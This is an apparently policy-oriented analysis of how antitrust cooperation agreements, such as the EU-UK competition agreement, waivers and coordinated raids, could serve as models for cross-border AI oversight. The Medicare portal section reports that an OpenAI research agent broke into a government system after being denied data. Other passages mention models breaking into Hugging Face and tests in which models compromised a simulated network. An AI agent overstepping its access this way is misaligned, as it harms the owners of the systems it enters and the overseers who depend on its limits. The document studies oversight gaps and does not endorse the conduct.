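The agreement may now be in force, but public records don't confirm it. The UK government marked it "not in force" when it presented the text to Parliament in April. The EU's Official Journal published it on October 19, according to InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026), a notice from a documentation center in Valencia that gives no date of entry into force. Under Article 14, the agreement takes effect on the first day of the second month after the month in which the second side reports that it has finished its approval procedure. If that report came in October, the agreement took effect on December 1, and if it came in November, the agreement will take effect on January 1, 2027.

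The agreement, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, is short. Article 1 states its purpose, which is to make enforcement more effective through cooperation and coordination. Article 2 matters more because it defines who and what the agreement covers. On the EU side, it covers the Commission and the 27 national competition authorities, but only when they apply EU competition law. On the UK side, it covers only the CMA, not sector regulators such as Ofcom, which can also enforce competition law in their own industries. According to Mondaq, no earlier EU cooperation agreement let a foreign authority deal directly with the member states' authorities.

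Article 2 also lists the statutes that count as competition law, together with any later amendments or replacements. White & Case notes that the list omits the EU's Digital Markets Act, the UK's equivalent regime for large technology companies, and the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The firm expects informal cooperation on technology regulation to continue anyway. The list also omits the public-interest side of UK merger cases, such as a minister's intervention on national security grounds. If an authority changes its name or hands its functions to another body, the agreement applies to the successor.

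Article 3 requires an authority to notify its counterparts if it thinks its enforcement is likely to affect the other side's important interests. Notice is due promptly after the first publication of an investigative step. White & Case calls this relatively late and expects officials to talk earlier. The authority that opens the case also decides whether the other side's interests are at stake, so a counterpart that disagrees has little basis to object.

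Under Article 4, authorities that pursue the same or related cases "may agree" to coordinate. Any of them may limit or end the coordination at any time by telling the others, without giving reasons or waiting out a notice period. Authorities need this freedom because merger deadlines differ and none can risk losing a case over a partner's delay. But it also means that no authority can safely make its case depend on work that another has promised to do.

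Articles 5 to 9 deal with negative comity and with the sharing and protection of information. The remaining articles concern the running of the agreement:

- Article 10 lets the Commission and the CMA ask each other for a dialogue on technical matters.
- Article 11 provides for a joint review, which the two sides must begin within two years of entry into force if either requests it.
- Article 12 confirms that the agreement requires no change to domestic law and cannot stop an authority from doing what domestic law requires.
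- Article 13 allows communication by simple means such as email, unless the authorities see a need for something more secure.
- Article 14 lets either side end the agreement on 60 days' notice. It also excludes the trade deal's dispute settlement system, and ends the agreement automatically if the trade deal ends. Information that the authorities have already shared stays protected.

The new agreement's 60-day exit, review within two years and promise to leave domestic law unchanged all appear in the 1991 agreement. The biggest omission is positive comity. In *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement*, the law firm Freshfields considers the agreement mainly a formal version of what the authorities had done since 2021. That seems right for joint investigations. But the duties to notify and to seek an accommodation are new, and they will still apply after the officials who now know each other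 have moved on.

### What AI institutes have signed

AI testing bodies have so far used lighter forms of agreement. On April 1, 2024, UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed a memorandum between their countries' AI safety institutes, as both bodies were then called. It took effect immediately, five months after the two governments announced the institutes. The institutes planned to develop common evaluation methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, explore staff exchanges and share information about models' capabilities and risks.

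The US and UK institutes soon went beyond that plan. In late 2024, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The memorandum gave neither institute a right to see those models. The companies granted access, and the US institute's agreements with them included plans to collaborate with the UK institute. Cooperation under the memorandum therefore worked much like cooperation under a waiver in an antitrust case, where the authorities can do a great deal together as long as the company agrees.

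In September 2025 the British and American governments included cooperation between the two bodies in a broader, non-binding Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing. The United States suspended the deal in December over unrelated trade disputes. The 2024 memorandum did not depend on the deal, and this is a reason to keep agreements on testing separate from trade.

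The AI Office has taken part in similar arrangements. In 2024 it began a technical dialogue with the US institute, based on a joint political statement. That November, the Commission department that houses the office signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, covering information exchange, joint testing and standards. The title "administrative arrangement" suits the 1994 judgment, because an arrangement between two departments on research and testing is the kind of document the Commission can most safely sign by itself.

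Unlike the 1991 agreement, these documents do not commit either side to notify the other of an investigation or to weigh the other's interests before issuing an order. Two testing bodies without binding powers did not need such terms. The AI Office's partners, however, may want to know what it will do if a joint test reveals a breach of the AI Act, which a memorandum written for researchers does not cover.

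### A checklist for an AI enforcement agreement

Overseers would do best to prepare two documents at once. A memorandum on testing and incident contacts could be ready within months, and using it would show which problems come up. Meanwhile, the Commission could ask the Council for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement that covers enforcement.

In the binding agreement, the lighter option is enough for most clauses. The notice clause should take the stronger option from the start because an AI agent can spread between countries in hours. So should the clause on secure channels, because a file on the agent's methods could help an attacker. A clause on successors is easy to add and useful, as the British and American institutes have both changed their names since they signed their memorandum.

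| Clause | Lighter choice and the case for it | Stronger choice and the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Testing bodies only. They have no enforcement powers to negotiate over, so they can agree quickly. | Bodies with binding powers as well. Without them, the agreement cannot affect what a developer has to do. |
| Legal status | Non-binding. Ministers or agency heads can sign, and can revise the text as they learn. | Binding. It is harder for a new government to ignore, and domestic law may require it before protected information can move. |
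| Laws covered | A list of statutes and their replacements. Everyone knows what is included. | A description by subject, such as serious risks from frontier models. It covers new laws and overseers with different mandates, at the price of arguments about its limits. |
| Important interests | No definition. Governments can sign without settling their differences. | Examples, such as critical infrastructure or public safety. An overseer then has less room to decide that a partner's interests are not affected. |
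| Notice | After the first public step in an investigation. This protects secrecy. | Within a fixed number of hours after an overseer learns of a serious cross-border incident. A partner can then still limit the damage. |
| Joint work | Either side may leave at any time. Overseers with different deadlines will accept this. | Departure with short notice and a handover of agreed work. The other side does not lose its case along with its partner. |
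| Comity | Each side considers the other's interests before it acts. This requires no new powers. | Each side may also ask the other to act. This is useful when the developer is based abroad and the overseer there can issue orders. |
| Information | Public information, and whatever developers consent to share. No legislature has to act. | Confidential information without consent, with limits on its use. A developer under investigation can no longer block the exchange. |
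| Channels | Email between named contacts. This suits procedural documents. | An encrypted system and security-cleared staff, for model weights and details of vulnerabilities. |
| Disputes | Talks between officials. Courts and arbitrators stay out of decisions about which cases to pursue. | Referral to senior officials within days. Emergencies do not wait for a scheduled dialogue, though political pressure may grow. |
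| Review | One review within two years of entry into force, if either side requests it, as in the EU-UK agreement. Small overseers can manage this. | Every year and after any serious incident. Models change faster than markets do. |
| Successors and termination | Automatic transfer to renamed or replacement bodies, and an end if a wider trade deal ends. This keeps the agreement within an existing political framework. | The same transfer, but a separate life from any trade deal. A quarrel over tariffs then does not stop the exchange of safety warnings. Either way, information already shared should stay protected. |

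## Giving notice and gathering evidence in parallel

Authorities first use a cooperation agreement when one of them opens a case that matters to another. The authority that opened the case formally notifies the other, and the two can then decide whether to match their deadlines, interview witnesses together or search offices on the same morning. Each still works on its own case, using its own powers under its own law.

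### What triggers a notice, and when

The 1991 EU-US agreement spells out its triggers in unusual detail. Besides the general duty to notify, Article II lists cases that ordinarily call for a notice:

- conduct that takes place largely on the other side's territory
- a merger that involves a company incorporated there
- conduct that the other government appears to have required, encouraged or approved
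- a remedy that would require or forbid conduct there
- a case that bears on the other authority's own enforcement

The agreement also ties notices to stages of procedure. In a merger case, the US agencies must notify the Commission by the time they ask the companies for additional information. The Commission notifies the US agencies when it publishes notice of the deal, and again if it opens an in-depth review. In other cases, the notice should arrive early enough before formal charges for the other side's views to be considered.

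The 2026 EU-UK agreement has no such list. It requires notice only after the first published investigative step, and Freshfields observes that the authorities have typically begun to cooperate informally by then. The formal notice therefore mostly serves as a backstop for cases in which they have not yet been in contact.

Most memoranda between competition authorities contain a notification clause, but few define specific requirements, according to the OECD. One authority it surveyed said its duty to notify usually arises when a case reaches a particular stage. That trigger requires little judgment and is easier to apply, and to check afterwards, than a test of "important interests".

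### How much authorities use notices

Notices became more common between the two surveys by the OECD and the International Competition Network. In 2012, 32% of the authorities that answered had sent one and 42% had received one. By 2019, the shares were 54% and 66%. These figures exclude notices inside regional networks such as the EU's. Volumes were still low, averaging fewer than four notices a year per authority for any type of case, with mergers producing the most. The averages are rough because many authorities gave estimates and one authority accounted for about half of all notices received in 2012.

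Of the authorities that gave an opinion, 88% found notices useful. Canada said notices had revealed mergers that fell outside its filing rules but might still harm competition, and had led to joint work on remedies and evidence. Ecuador valued them for catching deals that companies should have reported. Mexico found them useful against cartels but not, so far, in merger cases, and thought they mattered less as authorities cooperated more.

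The skeptics mainly objected to formal notices sent through diplomatic channels. The United States said that demand for these notices arose almost fifty years earlier from disputes over "extraterritorial" enforcement, and that officials now contact one another directly. Authorities also learn of foreign cases from the trade press, public announcements and the companies themselves. Formal notices are therefore most useful between authorities that have little history of working together, as is the case for most AI overseers.

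### Matching timetables and interviews

Merger reviews run on legal deadlines that start when the companies file. Companies largely choose when to file, so authorities ask them to file at about the same time in each jurisdiction. The US agencies can also agree with the companies that the deal will not close before a certain date, and the Commission can pause its deadline if the companies are late with information. Without such adjustments, one authority may have to decide before another has finished collecting evidence.

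Authorities tell each other about timing more often than they coordinate it. In the 2019 survey, 34% said they frequently told foreign counterparts about the status of a merger review, but only 4% frequently coordinated the timing of reviews and decisions, and 41% never did. In cartel cases, 56% never coordinated timing. One authority said it sometimes limits cooperation because delay could make it miss its own deadlines.

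Cooperation can go much further when two authorities trust each other. In 2014 the Canadian Competition Bureau and the US Justice Department both reviewed Louisiana-Pacific's planned purchase of Ainsworth, a rival maker of wood panels. The OECD reports that the two teams held regular calls and compared their theories of how the merger would harm competition. The economists discussed their data and models. Officials also attended each other's depositions (interviews under oath), so each side could hear the answers and judge the witness for itself.

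### The marine hose raids

Surprise inspections need the most closely coordinated timing, because a search in one country warns cartel members everywhere else. The marine hose case of 2007 shows how authorities can manage this. Marine hose carries oil between tankers and storage facilities. Its main producers had run a worldwide cartel since 1986, and in later years they paid a British consultant to decide which of them would win each contract.

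Members of the cartel met at a hotel in Houston on May 1, 2007. The next day, US agents arrested eight executives from the UK, France, Italy and Japan in Houston and San Francisco, and searched sites across the US. The US Department of Justice's *Eight Executives Arrested on Charges of Conspiring to Rig Bids, Fix Prices* reports that the UK's Office of Fair Trading, a predecessor of the CMA, and the European Commission carried out searches in Europe at the same time. The European Commission (2007) confirmed that its officials had inspected producers in France, Italy and the UK on May 2 and 3, in coordination with the Justice Department.

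Japan's Fair Trade Commission inspected the headquarters and a plant of Yokohama Rubber on May 7, according to European Rubber Journal's *Yokohama blew whistle in marine hose case*. That was the first working day after Japan's spring holidays, but news of the arrests could have reached other companies in Japan in the several days before the inspection.

Yokohama had made the operation possible by confessing. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) explains that the company's application for immunity prompted the Commission's investigation, and a Japanese newspaper reported that it also won immunity in the United States and Japan. An authority that had heard from Yokohama directly did not need a foreign counterpart to send it the evidence, so the authorities mainly had to agree on a date and keep it secret.

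In January 2009 the Commission fined five other groups a total of €131.5 million, while Yokohama avoided a fine of €14.4 million. Three British executives pleaded guilty in the United States under agreements that let them return to the UK to serve their sentences, an arrangement that the law firm Simpson Thacher called unusual. In 2008 they became the first people to go to prison under the UK's criminal cartel offense.

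The Commission publicly confirmed the searches on May 3, a day after they began. A notice sent on the timetable of the new EU-UK agreement would have arrived too late to help plan them. Later in 2007, South Africa joined the EU and the United States in simultaneous raids on freight forwarders, which the OECD gives as another example of raids coordinated through informal contact.

### Collecting evidence for another authority

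In the marine hose case, each authority carried out searches for its own investigation. In investigative assistance, by contrast, one authority helps with another's investigation, for example by questioning a witness, demanding documents or searching an office on its behalf. The helping authority may have no case of its own, which makes such assistance valuable because evidence is sometimes in a country whose authority has no reason to investigate.

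An Italian case shows how one authority can gather evidence for another when the law allows it. Italy's competition authority suspected the drug maker Aspen of charging unfair prices for cancer drugs, and two Aspen companies had their offices in Dublin. Under an EU regulation, the Italian authority asked its Irish counterpart for help. Irish officials inspected the offices and sent the documents to the Italian authority, which added them to its case file.

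Outside regional networks, such help is rare. In 2019, 40% of the authorities that answered had experience with it, up from 31% in 2012. The vast majority of those with experience reported fewer than five requests over about six years. Some authorities counted only formal requests, so these figures probably understate how common informal help is.

The main obstacle is that many authorities may legally use their compulsory powers only to enforce their own country's law, so they need a statute or treaty before they can use them to help a foreign authority. Courts can send each other letters of request, but one authority called that route burdensome and slow. Treaties on mutual legal assistance in criminal matters also take time, and may not help if one country treats cartels as crimes and the other does not. Even a willing partner may have weaker powers than the authority asking for help. Someone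 also has to pay for the work, and New Zealand's law lets its authority charge the costs to the authority that made the request.

AI overseers would run into these obstacles sooner. The UK and US testing bodies have no compulsory powers to use on another overseer's behalf, and the AI Office may use its own only to supervise compliance with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. The Act gives it no power to search a developer's offices, so it could not carry out a search for a foreign overseer, as the Irish officials did for Italy.

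### Who must report an AI incident

An overseer cannot notify others of an incident it has not heard about. At least six companies knew of the marine hose cartel, and any of them could gain by confessing first. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, the developer may be the only party that knows, in which case it faces no pressure to report before someone else does. AI oversight therefore depends more than antitrust enforcement on a legal duty to report.

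| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay". The code of practice sets 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
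| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour report goes to a suitable public safety or law enforcement agency. |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

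The EU deadlines set in days come from the voluntary code of practice and run from when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

None of these laws requires anyone to send reports to a foreign authority. SB 53 allows California officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but its list of recipients includes no foreign body. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable arrangements, but does not oblige it to warn them. In its assessment of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference identifies cross-border exchange of risk information and joint exercises as particularly evident gaps.

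The thresholds also leave out incidents that a foreign government would want to know about. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. For the most part, the law covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposes data will usually fall well short of these thresholds.

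OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, about a month after the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). With a lower reporting threshold, California would learn of more incidents, but a country whose systems an agent had entered would still depend on someone choosing to tell it.

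### The Medicare portal breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an Australian case almost hour by hour, using documents that the government released to parliament in November.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

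OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing what the company described as billions of past agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only nine days after the email.

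OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took nine more to alert its own senior officials. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious at the company's delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized, conceded that it "should have handled our response better" and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

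An antitrust-style notice between overseers would probably have saved little of this time. Such a notice comes from an authority that already has a case, and nothing in the public record shows that an American overseer knew of the breach before Australia did. SB 53 probably did not require a report, since nobody was hurt. The closest match is the EU code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If that limit had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 17, but to the EU rather than Australia.

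Australia needed a rule requiring the developer to notify the affected country directly. It could impose such a rule itself, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A notice between overseers would still be useful as a second route, for instance when a developer reports one incident to the AI Office and the developer's logs show that the same agent also entered systems in other countries.

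The nine-day delay inside the Australian government is easier to fix. Services Australia had a cybersecurity operations center that worked around the clock, but the developer's warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Many competition authorities described a milder form of this problem in the 2019 survey, saying that cooperating with a new partner is harder partly because they do not know whom to call. Without a treaty, each AI overseer could publish a contact point that someone monitors at all hours and test it with a practice message.

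### What the joint tests covered

AI institutes have more experience of testing models together than of warning each other about incidents. Their international network has run three joint exercises.

The first, in November 2024, was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, for academic knowledge, multilingual ability and made-up answers. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the results, which made it hard to reproduce another institute's score.

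The February 2025 exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages and against some types of harm than others. Automated grades sometimes differed from those of human reviewers, so an institute that relies on automated grading alone may misjudge a model in languages its staff do not speak.

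The same group turned to AI agents in July 2025. One part of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the other with cybersecurity. Participants ran both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the aim was to improve the tests, not to rank the models. It warns that a test can miss risks if it checks only an agent's final answer and not the steps leading to it. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) again reports as the main lesson that small changes in design can significantly affect results.

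The Australian government does not list the United States, home to most frontier AI developers, among the participants in the second and third exercises.

These exercises make it easier for one overseer to interpret another's results, much as common economic methods helped the Canadian and American teams in the Louisiana-Pacific case. But the participants chose the models and the questions, suspected nobody of breaking a law and needed no evidence from inside a company. An investigation of the Medicare breach, by contrast, would have to establish what the agent did, who at OpenAI knew and when, and whether the company's controls had failed. That evidence is in the company's logs and messages, which a benchmark cannot reveal. Even perfect test methods would not ensure that an institute was notified of a breach.

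### When one country holds the evidence

Testing can, however, give one government important evidence about a company based in another country. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports tests of two OpenAI models. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favored them because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber capabilities.

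The UK institute cannot order OpenAI to do anything about this. The AI Office can, but it did not run the tests, and no published agreement obliges the institute to tell it when a test produces such a result. The institute made this result public, but a public account has to leave out details that would help attackers, and the institute could have chosen not to publish.

A duty to notify could close much of this gap without requiring anyone to share confidential material. The trigger could be a fixed event, such as a completed test that supports a developer's highest risk rating, so officials would not have to debate whose interests are affected. The notice would need to state only which model the institute tested, when, and for what kind of risk. If the model is on sale in the EU, the AI Office could use its powers to demand the relevant records from the developer. The authorities in the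 marine hose case likewise got their evidence from Yokohama, not from one another.

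## Exchanging confidential information

An authority that has been notified of a case often wants to see what the notifying authority has found so that it can act. Most of the useful evidence is companies' confidential information, which the law treats very differently from an authority's own views.

An antitrust authority can usually share information about its own work on a case with a foreign counterpart. The OECD calls this "agency confidential information". It includes the fact that the authority has opened a case, how it defines the market, how it thinks the conduct does harm and which remedies it is considering. Officials don't make this information public, but in many countries no law stops them from sharing it abroad. Some authorities can share it only within a regional network, and others want to know how the counterpart protects confidential information before they discuss anything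 sensitive.

An antitrust authority's files hold companies' customer lists, costs and business plans, as well as the confessions of cartel members, and the law generally forbids staff to pass these on. Countries also disagree about what counts as confidential. Some look at the content, some protect anything that an authority obtained by compulsion, and some protect whatever the company asks them to. Case teams in two countries can therefore discuss whether a merger would raise prices, but they generally may not show each other the internal company emails on which they base their views.

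### How a waiver works

Authorities most often get around this restriction with a confidentiality waiver, a company's written consent to the exchange of information it has supplied. The process usually goes as follows:

1. The authorities establish that they are looking at the same matter. In a merger this is easy, because the companies have normally announced the deal and can say where else they have filed.
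2. One authority asks the company for a waiver, or the company's lawyers offer one. Some authorities have a standard form, which saves negotiation.
3. The company limits the scope. It names the authorities and the case, and it can leave out particular documents. Communications with its lawyers normally stay out.
4. The company checks what will happen to the information abroad. It wants to know whether the receiving authority will keep the material secret and whether a court or a freedom of information request could force it out.
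5. The authorities exchange documents, or simply talk about them openly. A waiver permits them to do this but does not oblige them to. If they also want to exchange evidence from customers or competitors, they need separate waivers from those companies.

In cartel cases, a company that has confessed can choose between two common forms of waiver. A procedural waiver lets authorities discuss the timing of searches and the fact that the company has applied for leniency. A full waiver also covers the content of the confession.

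The CMA and the FTC used waivers in 2019, when both reviewed Illumina's planned purchase of Pacific Biosciences, a rival maker of DNA sequencing systems. The companies consented to the agencies exchanging their information, without any guarantee that this would help them. The agencies also held regular calls. Both concluded that the deal might harm competition, and the companies abandoned it in January 2020.

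### Why merging companies consent and cartel members often do not

Merging companies usually benefit from letting competition authorities share their confidential information. They want permission to close the deal, and every month of delay costs them money. Authorities that can compare evidence are less likely to request the same documents twice or demand conflicting remedies. Refusing consent also makes officials wonder whether the company has given each authority a different account.

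Cartel members have less reason than merging companies to grant a waiver, because they have no deal to close. A waiver gives a second authority evidence it can use to impose another fine and, in some countries, prison sentences. It may also help customers who sue for damages. A company that has already confessed to both authorities has less to lose, but it may still fear American plaintiffs, who can demand documents from their opponents. Many companies confess to the European Commission orally so that they create no document of their own for these plaintiffs to obtain. A company with this concern may agree to a procedural waiver but refuse a full one.

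The 2019 survey of competition authorities fits this pattern. Of the authorities that answered, 67% had cooperated through waivers and the exchange of business information in merger cases, 51% in cartel cases and 33% in cases about a single company's conduct. Most authorities with experience of waivers reported no difficulty getting them. This probably understates the difficulty, because 12 of the 43 authorities that could use waivers did not actively seek them, and an authority that expects a refusal may not ask. Reported difficulties included suspects who would not consent, disputes over scope, and deadlines too short for negotiation.

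Some authorities would not want every company to consent to having its information shared. One told the OECD that companies may be reluctant to confess if they expect the authority to share their confessions with countries that could also fine them. Fewer leniency applications would leave authorities with less evidence to exchange.

### How authorities rank the obstacles

Authorities in the survey also rated the obstacles to their cooperation. Of the 33 that rated the importance of legal limits, 61% rated it high and the rest medium. Legal limits ranked highest of all the obstacles on both importance and frequency. Missing waivers came second on importance, with 45% of 33 authorities rating them high, but 61% of the 41 authorities that rated their frequency said they "seldom" or "never" caused trouble. Missing waivers thus seem to matter a great deal in a small share of cases, which probably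 includes many of the cases in which the company has something to hide.

Besides secrecy rules, the law can limit an authority's power to gather evidence for a foreign counterpart. In August 2016 the Norwegian competition authority asked its Danish counterpart for help with a case that involved a company in Denmark. Their agreement already allowed notices and the exchange of confidential information, but permission to exchange evidence was of little use while neither authority had the evidence. The agreement did not allow the Danes to inspect a company or gather other facts for Norway, and Norway could not use the EU's rules on such help because it is not a member. The Norwegians confined their formal action to Norway and asked the company in Denmark to provide information voluntarily. A revised agreement in 2017 fixed the problem.

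### Second-generation agreements

Second-generation agreements remove the need for a waiver. By 2019, only seven authorities in the survey could exchange confidential information outside a regional network without a waiver, up from six in 2012.

The International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act, an American statute of 1994, lets the Justice Department and the FTC make agreements with foreign antitrust authorities under which each side can give the other evidence from its files. Each side can also use its powers to collect new evidence for the other, even if the conduct would be legal in its own country. The foreign authority must offer comparable help and protect confidential information about as well as American law does. The American agencies must publish a proposed agreement for comment before they conclude it. They cannot share merger filings or classified national security information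 under the Act, and they can share grand jury evidence only with a court's permission.

Australia was a natural first partner for the United States because its laws already let it help foreign regulators. The 1999 agreement between the two countries covers documents, testimony and searches.

The EU and Switzerland signed their antitrust cooperation agreement in May 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. An authority may share confidential information without the consent of the company that provided it only if both authorities are investigating the same or related conduct and the other authority has asked for it in writing. Sharing information from leniency applicants and companies that settle always requires their consent. The receiving authority cannot use the information to punish individuals.

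The competition authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States adopted a joint framework in September 2020. Its main part is a memorandum, which cannot override any country's secrecy laws. It also includes a model agreement that pairs or groups of authorities can adapt if they want to exchange confidential information and gather evidence for each other. The framework saves drafting time, but the authorities still have to negotiate each agreement and find a legal basis for it in their own countries' laws.

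Few authorities have gone this far, partly because of the law. The OECD found that secrecy rules often come from general statutes on trade secrets, privacy or the duties of officials, so amending competition law would not change them. Companies also lobby against exchanges that they cannot veto, since information leaked abroad could reach competitors or plaintiffs. A clause in the US statute on using evidence outside antitrust cases also worried foreign governments. In 2007 a commission that Congress had set up to review antitrust law recommended clarifying that agreements need not allow such use.

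Low demand may matter as much, because authorities cooperate most on mergers, where companies usually consent to the exchange and the American statute excludes merger filings. The OECD recommended in 2014 that governments consider laws allowing exchange without consent, but the survey five years later shows that this changed little.

### The EU-UK rules on shared information

Articles 6 to 9 of the EU-UK competition agreement, as published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, are a useful recent model for handling shared evidence. They give the authorities no new right to exchange it. Under Article 6, authorities may share information only as far as their own laws already permit, and none has to share anything. If two authorities are working on related cases and one of them requests it, they must consider asking whether the companies would consent in writing. The preamble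 adds that the EU's authorities can give the CMA only what they collected themselves, so the French authority cannot pass on a document it received from the German one.

The rules are stricter after an exchange. A receiving authority needs the sender's written approval before it gives the information to another body at home or to a competition authority in a third country. The agreement bars it from passing the information to a third-country body that is not a competition authority, even if the sender agrees.

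Article 7 contains the use limitation, which restricts what an authority may do with information it receives. The authority may use the information only to enforce competition law, unless the sender consents to another purpose. It may use the information as evidence only on the subject for which the sender collected it. If the sender's law has no similar penalty for individuals, the receiving authority may use the information against them only if the sender collected it with equivalent respect for their rights of defense, and even then may not use it to imprison anyone.

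Article 8 requires secrecy, including about the fact that an authority has asked for information. If domestic law forces a disclosure, the receiving authority must tell the sender promptly and work with it to minimize what is disclosed. Under Article 9, an authority that finds it has misused or leaked information must promptly inform the sender, and the two must discuss how to limit the harm to the companies or people concerned. The article does not require them to tell the company.

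These rules would already affect AI developers in a competition case. Suppose the Commission investigates a developer for abuse of dominance and, with the developer's consent, sends the CMA internal documents that also describe how the company tests its models. The CMA could show them to the UK's AI Security Institute only if the Commission approved in writing. It could not give them to the US federal testing center at all. Even the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would need the CMA's consent to use evidence the CMA had supplied.

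The ban on sharing information with other third-country bodies works in competition law because nearly every country has a competition authority. AI overseers include institutes, ministries and offices inside financial regulators, and some of them will change. An AI agreement would do better to list the permitted recipients, let officials update the list, and require the sender's approval before information goes to anyone else.

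### What the AI Act allows

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that they strictly need, must secure it against intrusion, and must delete it once they no longer need it. But the fifth paragraph allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries". They must first conclude a confidentiality arrangement with the country, and the arrangement must guarantee adequate protection.

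This paragraph does not require the developer's consent. The EU therefore already has a statutory basis for something close to a second-generation agreement on AI, which most competition authorities still lack. To use that basis, the EU needs a partner and an arrangement.

No arrangement for regulators to exchange confidential information about frontier models was public in early December 2026. The Commission's 2024 arrangement with Singapore covers information exchange, but it concerns research and joint testing and predates the AI Office's enforcement powers. In Britain, an opposition MP recently asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with the United States Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. The answer of December 3, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentions regular engagement, a G7 meeting and the AI Security Institute's testing, but no arrangement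 for sharing information. Governments may have confidential arrangements, but a developer that had not seen the terms could hardly check that they protected its secrets.

The phrase "regulatory authorities" may also cause trouble. Neither the British institute nor the US federal center regulates anyone, so developers could argue that the Commission may not send their secrets to either body. An arrangement could avoid this dispute by naming the government department responsible for each body as the recipient, if that department has regulatory duties.

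The AI Office would also need to receive information from its foreign counterparts. The British institute gets its access through agreements with developers, so the terms of those agreements largely determine what it may pass on. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Until the two countries change their laws or their agreements with developers, the AI Office could lawfully send more information than it received.

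### When a developer would consent

For now, AI overseers depend on waivers. A developer asked for one would consider what it would gain and who could use the information against it, much as other companies do.

| Information | Consent is likely if | Refusal is likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a test before release | The recipient also tests models and would otherwise repeat the work | The recipient can fine the developer or restrict the model |
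| Logs of an incident | The developer has already told the affected country and wants to show that it fixed the problem | The logs could support a fine, a prosecution or a claim for damages |
| Security flaws that a model found in other companies' products | The recipient can warn the owners or help them make repairs | The owners have not yet fixed the flaws, or the developer's government objects |
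| Data on training methods and research | A few named experts can read it on the company's premises | The recipient wants copies, which could leak to rivals |

The pre-release tests that the British and American institutes ran together in 2024 belong in the first row. Neither institute could punish the companies, and one joint exercise took less effort than two separate ones.

AI overseers have less leverage than merger authorities, though. A merging company consents partly because it cannot close the deal until the reviews end. A frontier AI developer can usually release a model without waiting for anyone, so it loses little by refusing. It can also consent in one country but not another. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision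 led to fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier models in future. If that happened, the British would depend on what the Americans could tell them, which the developer could also limit.

Incident logs would probably be the hardest to obtain. They show what an agent did and may show what staff knew, so a developer that has broken into someone's computers is more like a cartel member than a merging company. A cartel member can win immunity by confessing first, but AI law has no comparable program, so a developer that hands over its logs gets no protection in return. Overseers could make consent easier by asking for a procedural waiver first. The waiver would let them tell each other that they hold logs from the same incident, and say which dates the logs cover and which countries they mention. Each could then demand the logs from the developer if its own law allows it.

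### Anthropic's redactions

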